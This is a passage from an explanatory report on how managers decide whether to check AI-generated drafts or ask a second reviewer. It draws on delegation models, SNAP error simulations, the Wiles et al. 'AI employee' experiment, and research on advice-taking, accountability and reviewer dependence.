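| Supervisor again | 24 errors, 15 minutes a draft | 6 errors, 3.8 minutes a draft |
| Colleague who catches 60% | 24 errors, 15 minutes a draft | 24 errors, 15 minutes a draft |
| Colleague who catches 30% | 12 errors, 7.5 minutes a draft | 12 errors, 7.5 minutes a draft |

With 30 invisible errors, further self-review would take the supervisor 4.6 minutes and save only 3.8, so it is no longer worthwhile. Asking even the weaker colleague is now worthwhile if the handover takes less than about 3 minutes a draft.

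The number of errors caught is 60 in both situations, so the supervisor cannot use it to tell them apart. Errors that escaped earlier checks are a better guide. If another ten minutes with the same document would have exposed most of them, the supervisor should check for longer. If finding them took knowledge or records that the supervisor did not have, more reading will not help. The accounting errors that most participants missed in the emissions experiment may have been of this second kind.

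Applications for SNAP, a US programme that helps low-income households buy food, can contain errors that nobody could find in the file. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated several ways to double-check applications before the first payment. An AI system could detect that a caseworker had miscopied the wages from a pay stub, but income from a job the applicant never mentioned would probably leave no trace in the documents. State auditors who check a sample of cases interview the household again and collect new information, which can reveal what the file leaves out.

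For errors that show up in the file, the simulation suggests telling reviewers where to look could save a lot of time. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking one part of a case takes 10 minutes and corrects its errors half the time. Checking a specific discrepancy flagged by AI was assumed to take 5 minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, reviewing the riskiest cases without AI flags cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with flags. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can flag SNAP errors this well.

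### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's model counts the time an error takes from other departments the same as the supervisor's own time. Suppose that an escaped error still takes 600 minutes of the company's time, but only 60 of those minutes are the time of the manager who approved the budget. The manager's own threshold is then 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. If the tool gets 10% of its drafts wrong, the manager gains nothing by checking them, although a 12-minute check of each draft would be best for the company. Approving the drafts unread uses about 42 more minutes of company time per draft than that check would.

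Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict in a model of a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI without checking, or hand it over and check the result. The worker bears the full cost of the effort but only part of the loss when the work is wrong. If the worker succeeds with probability *p*<sub>w</sub> and the AI with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>, the chance of success after delegating is

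*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) φ *p*<sub>w</sub>,

where φ is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches. The last term is there because the worker redoes the task after finding an error, and may get it wrong.

In the researchers' main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the organisation. The organisation also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself. It therefore wants more checking than the worker chooses to do, even if the worker is diligent and judges the AI correctly.

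In the model, a small change in ability can also cause an abrupt change in behaviour. The worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. In the illustration, workers get 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. Two workers might be equally fast, at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is fastest, but have checking abilities of 0.35 and 0.36. The model's formulas imply that the first does everything by hand, while the second delegates everything and checks it, catching about 35% of the AI's errors. The second worker gets about 74% of tasks right, slightly less than the first.

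A better AI can make the results worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, an equally fast worker with a checking ability of only 0.1 switches from doing the work by hand to delegating it unchecked, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The worker is still better off, because they value the effort saved more than the successes lost.

Huang and colleagues do not test whether workers behave like this. The sharp switch depends partly on the assumption that delegating more adds no increasing burden of its own, and when they add one, some workers delegate only part of their work. They also fit the model to one clinician's readings of chest X-rays, where success meant getting all 14 findings right. The clinician succeeded in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with AI, which cut the time taken by about a third. This comparison excludes the cases, about 5% of the total, in which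 the AI had been right and the clinician alone had been wrong, and those are enough to account for the difference of two.

Larger-scale evidence comes from an experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalysed. The consultants worked on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it finished 11.5 minutes faster than those without AI, but were right less often (60% compared with 84.5%). Lijo calculates that using the AI saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had little consequence for them. Lijo points out that the published data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

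Companies can try to close the gap by giving workers a larger share of the benefit when the work is right. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a fixed transfer of this kind helps with some workers and backfires with others. Rewarding checking directly works better in the model, because more workers check and fewer get worse results with AI than without it. But the employer has to be able to observe the checking. A record of which invoices a manager opened would help, but a manager could open them all without reading any.

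The US federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, though state agencies run the programme. Chohlas-Wood explains that from October 2027, the law will require states with a payment error rate of 6% or more to pay at least 5% of that cost. This gives states a strong reason to check more applications before paying, but some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme instead.

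## What did managers do in an experiment that offered a second reviewer?

Nearly all managers in an experiment by Wiles and colleagues asked for a second reviewer when doing so was free, but fewer than half did when it could cost them something. On average, managers treated the same drafts no differently when they came from an "AI employee" instead of an AI tool. But managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts caught fewer errors in the AI employee's drafts and asked for more help.

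The paper has gone through several versions. HRD covered the one published in July 2026, which reports a drop in error detection of about 16% among those managers. A preliminary draft of 13 March 2026 gives the same figure and describes the methods and results in detail. It dates the fieldwork to January 2025, which must be a slip for January 2026. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's public registration, dates the experiment to 9 to 16 January 2026, and Boston University's ethics board did not clear the study until December 2025.

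### Putting AI on the organisation chart

Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an AI agent that a company has given a formal role, with set tasks, access to data and perhaps some authority to act. The software is often the same as in an ordinary AI tool. According to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), Wiles became interested in the practice at a conference where two human resources executives said that treating agents as real employees raised productivity. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues say that some leaders hope the label will make AI feel less foreign to their staff, or show investors and customers how ambitious the company is.

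The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. About 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The respondents came from a commercial network of experts and most were in the US, so the 23% is not a reliable estimate for companies in general.

According to the managers, 31% of companies that list AI agents have more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of other companies. Managers at the companies that list agents are less senior on average and more likely to have a boss who encourages them to use AI. They are also slightly more likely to say that they review AI-generated content thoroughly (66% compared with 59%), which makes the experiment's results more surprising.

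### Five documents in twenty minutes

Of the managers surveyed, 857 came back for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers read budgets and HR managers read job descriptions.

The drafts were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly gave each manager one of three descriptions of where they came from:

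- The tool group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool that they had recently started using.
- The AI-employee group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined their team six months ago as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- The human-employee group read the same about Alex, a person who had come from a similar role at another company.

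Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of a reviewer's flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate).

The manager who read the twenty budgets had a precision of 75% (3 out of 4) and a catch rate of 60%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Flagging all twenty would score 0.40, because precision would fall to 25%. Flagging a single budget that was certain to be wrong would score 0.33, because the catch rate would be 20%.

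The tool group averaged 0.48. These managers caught about 41% of the planted errors, and about 70% of their flags were right. To finish all five documents, they could spend an average of only four minutes on each, so the low catch rate is not surprising.

### What it cost to ask for help

After the review, the managers answered two questions about a second opinion. The first was whether they would like someone to do an additional review of their documents. In the tool group, 98% of managers at companies without listed agents said yes, so their answers were of little use for identifying who needed help.

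In the second question, managers could gain or lose tickets, presumably for a prize draw. Those who asked for a reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who did not ask kept the tickets they had. Under this rule, only 45% of the same managers asked for a reviewer.

If *p* is the chance that a manager caught fewer than half of the errors, asking changes the expected number of tickets by

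3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3.

This is positive when *p* is above one half, so a manager who cared only about tickets would ask whenever a poor review seemed more likely than a good one. Since the tool group caught 41% of errors on average, more than half of its managers probably had a poor review. Some of those who did not ask must therefore have overrated their work or had other reasons.

The rule rewards managers for judging their own performance rather than whether another check is worthwhile. The manager who caught three of the five faulty budgets would lose three tickets for asking for a second review, even though two faulty budgets would go out without one. The experiment didn't account for the harm from those errors or the time the colleague would spend. It also recorded only whether managers asked, so it can't show how many errors a second reviewer would have found.

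### What the AI-employee label changed

Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 100, average F1 differed by less than half a point between the AI-employee and tool groups. The effects appeared only at companies that list AI agents, as this table shows on the same scale.

| Outcome | Tool group at companies that list AI agents | Effect of the AI-employee label there | Effect of the label at other companies |
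|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 44 | −6.9 | +1.5 |
| Catch rate | 37 | −7.1 | +1.5 |
| Precision | 70 | −7.7 | −1.2 |
| Asked for a reviewer with tickets at stake | 50 | +22.1 | −3.1 |
| Responsibility placed on oneself | 51 | −9.3 | +0.5 |
| Responsibility placed on the AI system | 19 | +8.4 | +1.7 |

Out of twenty errors in a set of documents, the managers at these companies would catch about seven when they thought the drafts came from a tool and six when they thought an AI employee had written them.

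The fall in precision has weaker statistical support than the fall in the catch rate, but it is a useful clue to why the managers caught less. If they had only become more reluctant to flag things, they would have kept their surest flags, and precision would normally have risen. A fall in both measures looks more like careless reading.

Greater trust in ALEX-3 doesn't seem to be the explanation. The AI-employee label did not significantly increase managers' willingness to let the drafter decide things without human intervention, while the human-employee label increased it by 25 percentage points. Wiles told HRD that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. This belief could explain some of the carelessness, but the experiment did not measure it.

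Wiles and colleagues prefer an explanation based on responsibility. Someone who uses a spreadsheet expects to answer for mistakes in it, while a mistake in a subordinate's work seems to belong partly to the subordinate. But a company cannot discipline an AI agent or hold it legally liable. One manager told the researchers, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI", and then blamed "the technology". Wiles and colleagues call the gap between who is blamed and who can face consequences an "accountability wedge".

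The experiment gives this explanation only modest support. The shift in responsibility at companies with listed agents differs from the shift elsewhere only at the 10% level of significance, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The managers also divided the responsibility after finishing their reviews, so some may have checked less because they felt less responsible, or others may have blamed the AI because they knew they had checked badly.

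Managers outside the experiment also disagree about who is responsible. In a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, reported in Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake*, about a quarter said they would hold the employee using an AI agent responsible for a serious mistake. Another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team.

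*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) points in the opposite direction. It found that pairing a person with an AI can make the person seem mainly responsible. The two results may be compatible if perceived responsibility depends on how independent the AI appears. A person working with a tool-like AI appears to be making the decisions, but giving the AI a job title and a place on the organisation chart makes it look more like a decision-maker.

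### Was the extra escalation unnecessary?

Press accounts mostly treat the extra requests for review as waste. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, O'Donnell (2026) writes that the managers escalated questionable work instead of trusting their own corrections, which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time. In *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who co-wrote the paper, calls it "passing the buck".

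Yet managers' decisions about whether to ask for help matched their performance better under the AI-employee label. Wiles and colleagues counted a decision as aligned if a manager asked for help after catching fewer than half of the errors, or did not ask after catching more than half. The label improved alignment by 20 percentage points more at companies that list AI agents than at other companies. Adding up the coefficients in the draft gives the share of aligned decisions at companies that list agents as about 51% under the tool label and about 68% under the AI-employee label.

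But that improvement does not mean the managers had become better judges of their own work. When most people in a group have done badly, more requests will improve alignment even if the requests are unrelated to individual performance. Suppose 80% of these managers caught fewer than half of the errors. If half of all the managers asked for help at random, 50% of the decisions would be aligned. If 70% asked at random, 62% would be aligned, because 56% would have asked after a poor review and 6% would have declined after a good one. That would account for most of the rise, and the rest is small enough to be chance.

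The managers' own assessments also suggest that they asked for a second reviewer more often without being much better at telling when they needed one. Their confidence in signing off the documents did not fall measurably when the quality of their reviews fell, and their requests did not match their own view of their performance any better.

Part of the colleague's work was avoidable, because these managers would have left fewer errors for someone else to find if they had read the AI employee's drafts as carefully as the tool's. But once they had read carelessly and missed about 70% of the errors, asking for help was sensible. A company that discouraged the additional requests without improving the first check would let more errors through.

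### Why reports give 16%, 17% and 18%

The 16% in the March draft is the fall in F1, which dropped 6.9 points from an average of 44. The draft calls this a reduction in "error catching", although F1 also depends on false alarms. O'Donnell and BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* write that managers caught 18% fewer errors. This probably refers to the catch rate, which fell 7.1 points. That is 19% of the tool group's average of 37, or 18% of the 39 that the statistical model implies for that group. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる* describes another version of the paper, with a new subtitle, in which the fall is 17%.

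These differences matter far less than the omission of the subgroup. O'Donnell and BCG both present the 18% as if it applied to managers in general, although the average effect across all managers was close to zero. The abstract in MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) and HRD both state clearly that the figure applies only to a subgroup.

The human-employee result has also been overstated. In the full sample, the human-employee and tool groups had almost identical F1 scores, but Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that managers checked most carefully when they thought a person had done the work.

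### How strong is the evidence?

The main results come from a small number of managers, so the estimates are imprecise. If the share of managers at companies with listed agents was about the same in the experiment as in the survey, the experiment included about 190 such managers, or just over 60 for each label. The label's effect on requests for help was 25 points larger at these companies than elsewhere, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 42 points. The effects on F1 differed by 8 points, with an interval of about 1 to 16. Small samples produce statistically significant results mainly when they happen to overestimate an effect, so a larger study would probably find smaller effects.

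In the draft, the researchers compare the effect of the AI-employee label between the two kinds of company on 24 measures, and four of the differences are significant at the 5% level. About one would be expected by chance, and two of the four, F1 and the catch rate, measure much the same thing. The strongest result, for requests for help, would at best narrowly survive a strict correction for 24 tests, and the result for F1 would not survive it.

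The subgroup result deserves considerably more weight if Wiles and colleagues predicted it in their analysis plan than if they found the pattern afterwards. They registered the trial on 6 January 2026, before the experiment began, but the public part of the registration does not mention organisation charts, and the full plan is not public. Their theoretical reason for the comparison is that a label should matter more where people have seen their own company take it seriously. They asked about organisation charts in the earlier survey, so the label could not have influenced the answers.

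The size of the effects also depends on how the researchers estimated them. Their main model combines the tool and human-employee groups to estimate how managers at companies with listed agents differ from others in general. Its coefficients imply that the AI-employee group at these companies had an F1 of about 0.40 and that about 68% of its managers asked for help. The tool group averaged 0.44 and 50%, so a direct comparison gives a fall of 4 or 5 points in F1 and a rise of 18 points in requests for help, instead of the headline 7 and 22. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the model's adjustments for differences between the groups, such as how well the managers had done on an earlier document, but it suggests that the headline figures are at the high end.

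Another difficulty is that companies chose for themselves whether to list AI agents on their organisation charts. Within the companies that did, the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the label itself can explain the difference between the groups. It is uncertain why the label had an effect only in those companies. Listing agents on the chart may be the reason, or it may only be a sign of something else about those companies.

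Wiles and colleagues tested three alternative explanations by dividing the managers according to whether they used AI daily, worked in the technology industry or worked for a company with more than 1,000 employees. None of these divisions produced the same pattern, so it is less likely that listing agents on the organisation chart is just a proxy for company size or enthusiasm for AI. They did not report a similar test for seniority, even though 43% of respondents at companies that listed agents were in the lowest of the three management ranks, compared with 30% elsewhere.

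The researchers included the human-employee group to test whether any employee label has the same effect as the AI-employee label. One estimate suggests that the human-employee label did not have that effect at companies with listed agents. If anything, managers there reviewed Alex's drafts slightly better than the tool's and asked for less help. The researchers also reran their main model with the human-employee group as the baseline and again found that the AI-employee label worked differently at these companies. This adds no new evidence, because changing the baseline leaves the key coefficients identical.

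The descriptions differed in more than the label. The tool was new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which might suggest a record of acceptable work. But Alex had been on the team for the same six months without a similar drop in review quality, so time on the team is probably not the whole explanation. The tool group also read that they had produced the drafts themselves with the tool, while the ALEX-3 group read that ALEX-3 had produced the drafts for them. Starting the work yourself may be a reason to check it, whatever the software is called.

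The task also differed from ordinary management. The result didn't affect anyone's budget, no colleague had to spend time on a review, and the managers had never worked with ALEX-3. A manager at work would know the agent's record and have to deal with the consequences of its mistakes, which could make the label matter less than it did in the experiment. But the label could also matter more to a manager who has spent months hearing colleagues say "Kevin made a mistake" about an AI agent, as people do at one company in Krass's account.

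Three of the March draft's four authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's think tank. BCG advises companies on introducing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the message that they need to do it carefully. This is no reason to dismiss the results, and the draft clearly reports that there was no average effect. The summaries for business readers are less careful. Kropp and colleagues list an erosion of professional identity and trust among the findings of their randomised experiment, but the March draft's evidence on identity and trust consists of survey correlations. The experiment found no significant effect of the AI-employee label on worries about job security.

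The researchers recommend that every AI agent have a human owner who answers for its work, that companies set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and that a second review add to the first check instead of replacing it. The experiment tested none of these measures. Kropp told Rogelberg that companies may still name their AI systems and put them on organisation charts, as long as they understand and manage how this can change people's behaviour.

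## What makes supervisors ask too seldom or too often?

An outside check is worth requesting if it would save more time than it takes. Overconfidence, worry about looking incompetent and a dislike of delay make people ask less often. People ask more often than they should when a second person's approval protects them from blame or when they don't have to pay for the reviewer's time. Most of the research is on work without AI, such as guessing tuition fees or auditing company accounts, so applying it to AI-generated drafts is an inference.

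### Misjudging one's own check

Supervisors can't see their own catch rate, so they have to guess how many errors remain from the number they found. A supervisor who found *F* errors and believes that their catch rate is *b* should expect to have missed about

*F* × (1/*b* − 1).

Supervisors who overestimate how many errors they catch can ask for outside checks too seldom, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound. In the earlier example of 1,000 budgets, 100 of them faulty, the supervisor found 60 errors. If the supervisor believes they catch 90% of errors, they will expect only about 7 more in the 940 drafts that look clean. A colleague who finds 60% of those would save about 2.5 minutes a draft, which is less than the 4.6 minutes the colleague spends reading it. But 40 errors actually remain, so the colleague would save 15 minutes a draft.

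An underconfident supervisor asks for outside checks too often. Suppose they check each draft for 12 minutes and find 92 of the 100 errors, but believe they catch only 70%. They will think they missed about 39 errors when they missed 8. A colleague's check will seem likely to save them 15 minutes a draft, but it would save only about 3.

Overconfidence is probably the more common problem. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), cites research showing that confident people tend to be more accurate than average but still overestimate their accuracy. In one of the paper's own experiments, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven US universities, then guessed how many of their estimates were within $2,000 of the truth. On average, their guesses were about two too high.

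The students then saw another student's estimates and could revise their own. Their confidence rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and they overestimated how many answers they had right by more than before. A second opinion may therefore reassure a supervisor more than it should. The experiment had no group that revised its answers without advice, so some of the increase may have come from looking at the questions again.

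Even supervisors who know how well they have done may ask for an outside check too seldom or too often. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment with managers, requests for a reviewer did not closely follow the managers' own view of their performance.

### Power makes people surer of themselves

Supervisors have authority over the work they approve, and a feeling of power seems to make people take less advice. In another experiment by See and colleagues, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars from photographs. The researchers then randomly asked some to write about a time they had power and others about a time they lacked it, while a control group wrote about recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's guesses and could change their own.

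The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (adviser's answer − first answer).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight averaged 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.28 in the low-power group and 0.26 in the control group. The advice was the correct value to the nearest dollar, although participants did not know this.

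Suppose a manager thinks that a unit's travel budget should be £100,000 and a colleague says £80,000. A manager who gives the colleague's figure a weight of 0.19 would settle on £96,200, and one who gives it a weight of 0.28 would settle on £94,400. Splitting the difference, which is usually a good strategy when neither person is known to be better informed, would give £90,000. So power makes some difference, but even people who don't feel powerful move much less than they probably should.

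The high-power group was also more confident in its first guesses, though no more accurate. This extra confidence explains part of the effect. The researchers found no sign that the rest came from paying less attention to other people's perspectives.

The evidence that power makes the final answer worse is weaker. In the tuition experiment, where the advice came from real students and varied in quality, the high-power group's final answers were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.086). The result is clearer when each group's final answers are compared with what they would have been if participants had averaged every answer with the adviser's. The high-power group's answers were $1,542 further from the truth than those averages would have been, while the low-power group's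 were $498 further.

See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of whom still had jobs, and asked coworkers to rate each person's openness to advice. Those with more power at work were rated slightly less open. But the raw correlation was −0.09, and it became statistically significant only after adjusting for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the coworkers thought the person was.

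Everyone in these experiments received advice without asking for it, so none of the studies tested whether powerful people ask less often. The researchers suggest that power may also make people less likely to seek help, which seems plausible. The experiments did measure how much people used the advice they received. That may matter just as much to a company, because a senior manager can ask for a second opinion on every budget and then disregard most of what comes back.

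### The fear of looking incompetent

In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) found that fear of looking incompetent stops people from asking for advice, and that this fear is often misplaced. They described their experiments in *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression* in Scientific American.

In one experiment, 199 students answered seven questions from an IQ test. Before starting, they could ask for advice from a partner who had supposedly answered the same questions, send the partner a friendly greeting, or send nothing. Half of the students earned a dollar for each correct answer, and 73.5% of them asked for advice. The other half were paid according to how competent their partner thought they were, and 32.7% of them asked.

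Fear may explain only part of the gap. Students who were paid according to their partner's opinion of them had less reason to care about getting the answers right, so some may have had no use for advice. A manager who signs a budget usually cares about both getting the figures right and making a good impression.

A second experiment tested how people judge someone who asks them for advice. The researchers gave 170 students a brain teaser, then a message from a simulated partner who was going to attempt it later. Students whose partner asked for advice rated the partner as more competent than did students whose partner only wished them well. Follow-up studies suggested that people think better of someone who asks for their advice because being asked flatters them.

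The benefit to the asker's image depends on the task and on whom they ask. Asking about a very easy task neither helped nor harmed it. People who were asked about a subject they knew they were bad at thought less of the asker. A manager who doubts a travel budget should therefore ask someone who knows about travel costs, which is also the best way to find the error.

These results are less reassuring for a manager who worries about a boss's opinion. Brooks and colleagues found that people were more impressed by someone who asked them for advice than by someone who asked somebody else. A boss who hears that a manager went to a colleague for help has not been flattered and may not be impressed. The partner in the experiment also asked for tips before attempting the task, whereas a manager who asks for a review hands over finished work, in which the colleague may find careless mistakes.

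There is also a reason to want independent confirmation of the advice paper, which Francesca Gino co-authored. In 2023 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, reported evidence of data tampering in four other papers she co-authored, all since retracted. The bloggers, who were later sued over the posts, wrote that as far as they knew none of her co-authors had helped collect the data for those studies.

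Scientific American describes a simulated performance review in which MBA students played managers and their bosses. The bosses found junior managers more likeable and competent when they responded to a bad review by asking how to improve. In a survey by See and colleagues, people whose coworkers described them as open to advice were much more likely to be seen as good leaders, but coworkers who like someone may rate them highly on everything.

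People also hold back because they don't want to be a burden. A study led by Anne Burmeister, described in the University of Cologne's *People who are aware of the advantages for both parties*, found that people were much more likely to seek advice once they learned that the adviser would benefit too. Research by Frank Flynn and Vanessa Bohns, also described in Scientific American, suggests that people underestimate how willing others are to help. Participants who had to ask for favours on a campus, such as borrowing a stranger's phone, expected to approach 50% more people than they needed to.

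An outside check is usually a bigger favor than lending a phone, and a supervisor may ask the same colleague for another one next week. Supervisors who ask often may be right to worry about being a burden.

### When waiting is worth it

Delay is sometimes a good reason not to ask. In the example where the supervisor missed 40 errors, the colleague's check saves a net 10 minutes or so per draft. If the colleague isn't free until tomorrow, waiting is worthwhile only when the company would lose less work time than that from the delay. When other departments need a routine budget today, the manager may be right to release it without the check.

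If an escaped error takes 6,000 minutes to sort out instead of 600, the colleague's check saves about 150 minutes a draft, and a day's wait is much easier to justify. A manager under pressure may treat both cases alike, because everyone notices a late budget but a wrong figure may go unnoticed for months.

### Asking for protection

Defensive escalation means asking for another review mainly to be able to say later that somebody else looked at the work. Because the request can protect the supervisor even if the reviewer never opens the file, the supervisor may choose someone senior or a colleague who approves things quickly, rather than a reviewer with the knowledge and time to find errors.

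Asking for an outside check also leaves a record, which careful reading usually does not. Fahn and Li, at the University of Hong Kong, argue in an opinion piece on AI-generated work that people check too little because checking is slow and largely invisible, while companies reward visible output. They suggest that catching a subtle error should help someone get promoted. If they are right, a manager may get more credit for sending a budget to a colleague than for spending the same time reading it.

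This gets worse when the supervisor gives up nothing by using a reviewer's time. For the supervisor who has checked every budget for 12 minutes and missed only 8 of the 100 errors, a colleague's check now saves about 3 minutes a draft and takes 4.6 minutes. Sending all the remaining drafts to the colleague therefore wastes more than 20 hours of the company's time, but the supervisor loses none of those hours and gains some protection. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, requests fell from 98% to 45% when asking could cost the managers something.

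That fall doesn't show how many of the managers wanted protection, because someone who thinks an extra check can do no harm will also accept a free one. A stronger hint that some wanted protection is that, at some companies, labeling the AI an employee made managers both accept less responsibility and ask for more help. But those managers also reviewed the work poorly, so they had good reason to ask.

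### Accountability before and after a decision

Making people answer for their decisions can lead them to think harder, but it can also make them defensive. According to Hall (2015), a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability can both weaken and strengthen people's biases. Hall also lists wasted resources among the bad effects researchers have linked to accountability.

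An experiment from 1989, *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, helps to explain why the effects differ. Its results supported three predictions, which would apply to the manager with the doubtful travel budget as follows:

- People who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, tend to move towards its view. If the finance director wants the budgets out by Friday, the manager approves them. If the director likes to see two signatures, the manager gets a second one for everything.
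- People who don't know what their audience thinks, and have not committed themselves, consider the question from several sides and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. This manager is more likely to notice which figures need another reader.
- People who have already committed themselves spend most of their effort on justifying their position. Once the manager has signed the budget, a question about the travel figure sounds like an accusation.

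In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described the last response as "generating reasons why you're right and your critics are wrong". He said it makes people more extreme and rigid.

The best time to ask managers to explain their checks is therefore before they sign, and the person who asks should not reveal which answer they want. A rule that punishes people only after an error has got through gives them a reason to collect signatures beforehand and to defend the draft afterwards. The 1989 experiment was about the views people express to an audience, so it is only indirect evidence about how they review documents.

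People in the same company may also answer to audiences with different tastes. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, gives the example of an advertising agency. Staff who handle client accounts are likely to favour the quantitative style of their supervisors, while the creative department favours empathy and personal judgement. Asking both groups to justify their decisions may only make each more attached to its own style. A manager whose boss is enthusiastic about AI may find it easier to defend approving its work than asking for more checking.

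### How auditors take advice

Financial auditors are the closest professional parallel to supervisors of AI-generated work. They examine figures that somebody else prepared, including estimates that depend on specialist knowledge, and people who can't check the figures themselves rely on their approval. *If You Want My Advice*, a study of how auditors consult each other, notes that they often struggle to maintain the knowledge and questioning attitude that complex estimates require. They therefore routinely ask other professionals, from designated experts to the coworker at the next desk. The study's sources on this practice include a 1997 study by Salterio and Denham.

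Audit firms encourage informal consultation because they believe it makes auditors more sceptical and improves their judgement, according to Goizueta Business School's *The challenge of accurately weighting contrary advice*. The advice helps only if auditors recognise when it is good. Kadous, Leiby and Peecher (2013), in *How Do Auditors Weight Informal Contrary Advice?*, studied what happens when a colleague disagrees with an auditor's first judgement.

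When auditors who were not specialists in the subject got advice from colleagues they were not close to, they sensibly gave it more weight if it was easier to justify. But if they had a stronger social bond with the adviser, they gave the advice a lot of weight whether or not it was well justified. Specialists were less prone to this.

Suppose the manager suspects that the travel budget is too high, but a friend in another department says it looks fine. The manager may drop a justified doubt without asking how the friend knows. If a near-stranger had said the same thing, the manager would probably have wanted to see the unit's travel plans. An embarrassed manager would also find a friend easiest to ask, so the fear of looking incompetent may lead supervisors to seek the advice they judge least carefully.

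This seems to conflict with the experiments on power, in which people gave advice too little weight, but that advice consisted of estimates from strangers, given without reasons. A manager could make both mistakes, dismissing a sound objection from an unfamiliar reviewer and giving in to a weak one from a friend. Asking every reviewer for evidence would make it easier to judge the advice on its merits.

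### Do people who use AI ask colleagues less?

AI may reduce requests for help simply because people can ask it questions in private. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups for a Harvard Business School working paper (June 2026), which Buteau summarises. Founders who had formally built AI into their companies' work were more likely to report fewer escalations than founders whose staff used it informally. They explained that employees could solve more problems with AI's help.

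This may be a real saving, but a founder would get the same impression if employees had started trusting AI with problems they should have taken to a person. The errors would appear later, if at all. The companies may also have differed in other ways, and the founders were describing problems that arise during work, not reviews of finished drafts. The survey therefore doesn't contradict the finding that managers at some companies ask for more reviews when a draft comes from an "AI employee".

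The same paper suggests that accurate information about AI would only partly correct people's decisions. Seeing optimistic rather than pessimistic evidence about AI in customer service raised founders' estimates of its performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let it work alone by about 4 points. But founders with similar views of AI's ability still differed widely in how much they would delegate. Managers who are told a tool's true error rate may likewise still differ in how often they ask for an outside check.

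Many workers in Lockey and Gillespie's survey admitted to hiding their use of AI. Hiding it can also lead people to hide their doubts about its output. An employee who passes off an AI-generated report as their own can hardly ask a colleague to check it for invented sources.

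## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, only 16% of errors get past both (0.4 × 0.4). In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so a second reviewer usually catches less than this suggests. A second review helps most when the second reviewer knows different things, uses different evidence or does not know what the first one concluded.

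### How much dependence costs

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have had formulas for this since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann published Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The formulas describe how likely a person is to fail at one task after a failure at the task before it. Applied to reviewers, with *N* as the second reviewer's usual miss rate, they give these miss rates for errors that the first reviewer has already missed:

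- *N* at zero dependence
- (1 + 19*N*)/20 at low dependence
- (1 + 6*N*)/7 at moderate dependence
- (1 + *N*)/2 at high dependence
- 1 at complete dependence

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five are versions of a single formula,

*a* + (1 − *a*)*N*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence. It is 0 at zero dependence, then 5%, about 14%, 50% and 100%. One way to read the formula is that the second reviewer repeats the first one's miss automatically in a share *a* of cases, and checks as well as usual in the rest.

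This table shows how many of 1,000 errors escape a pair of equally good reviewers.

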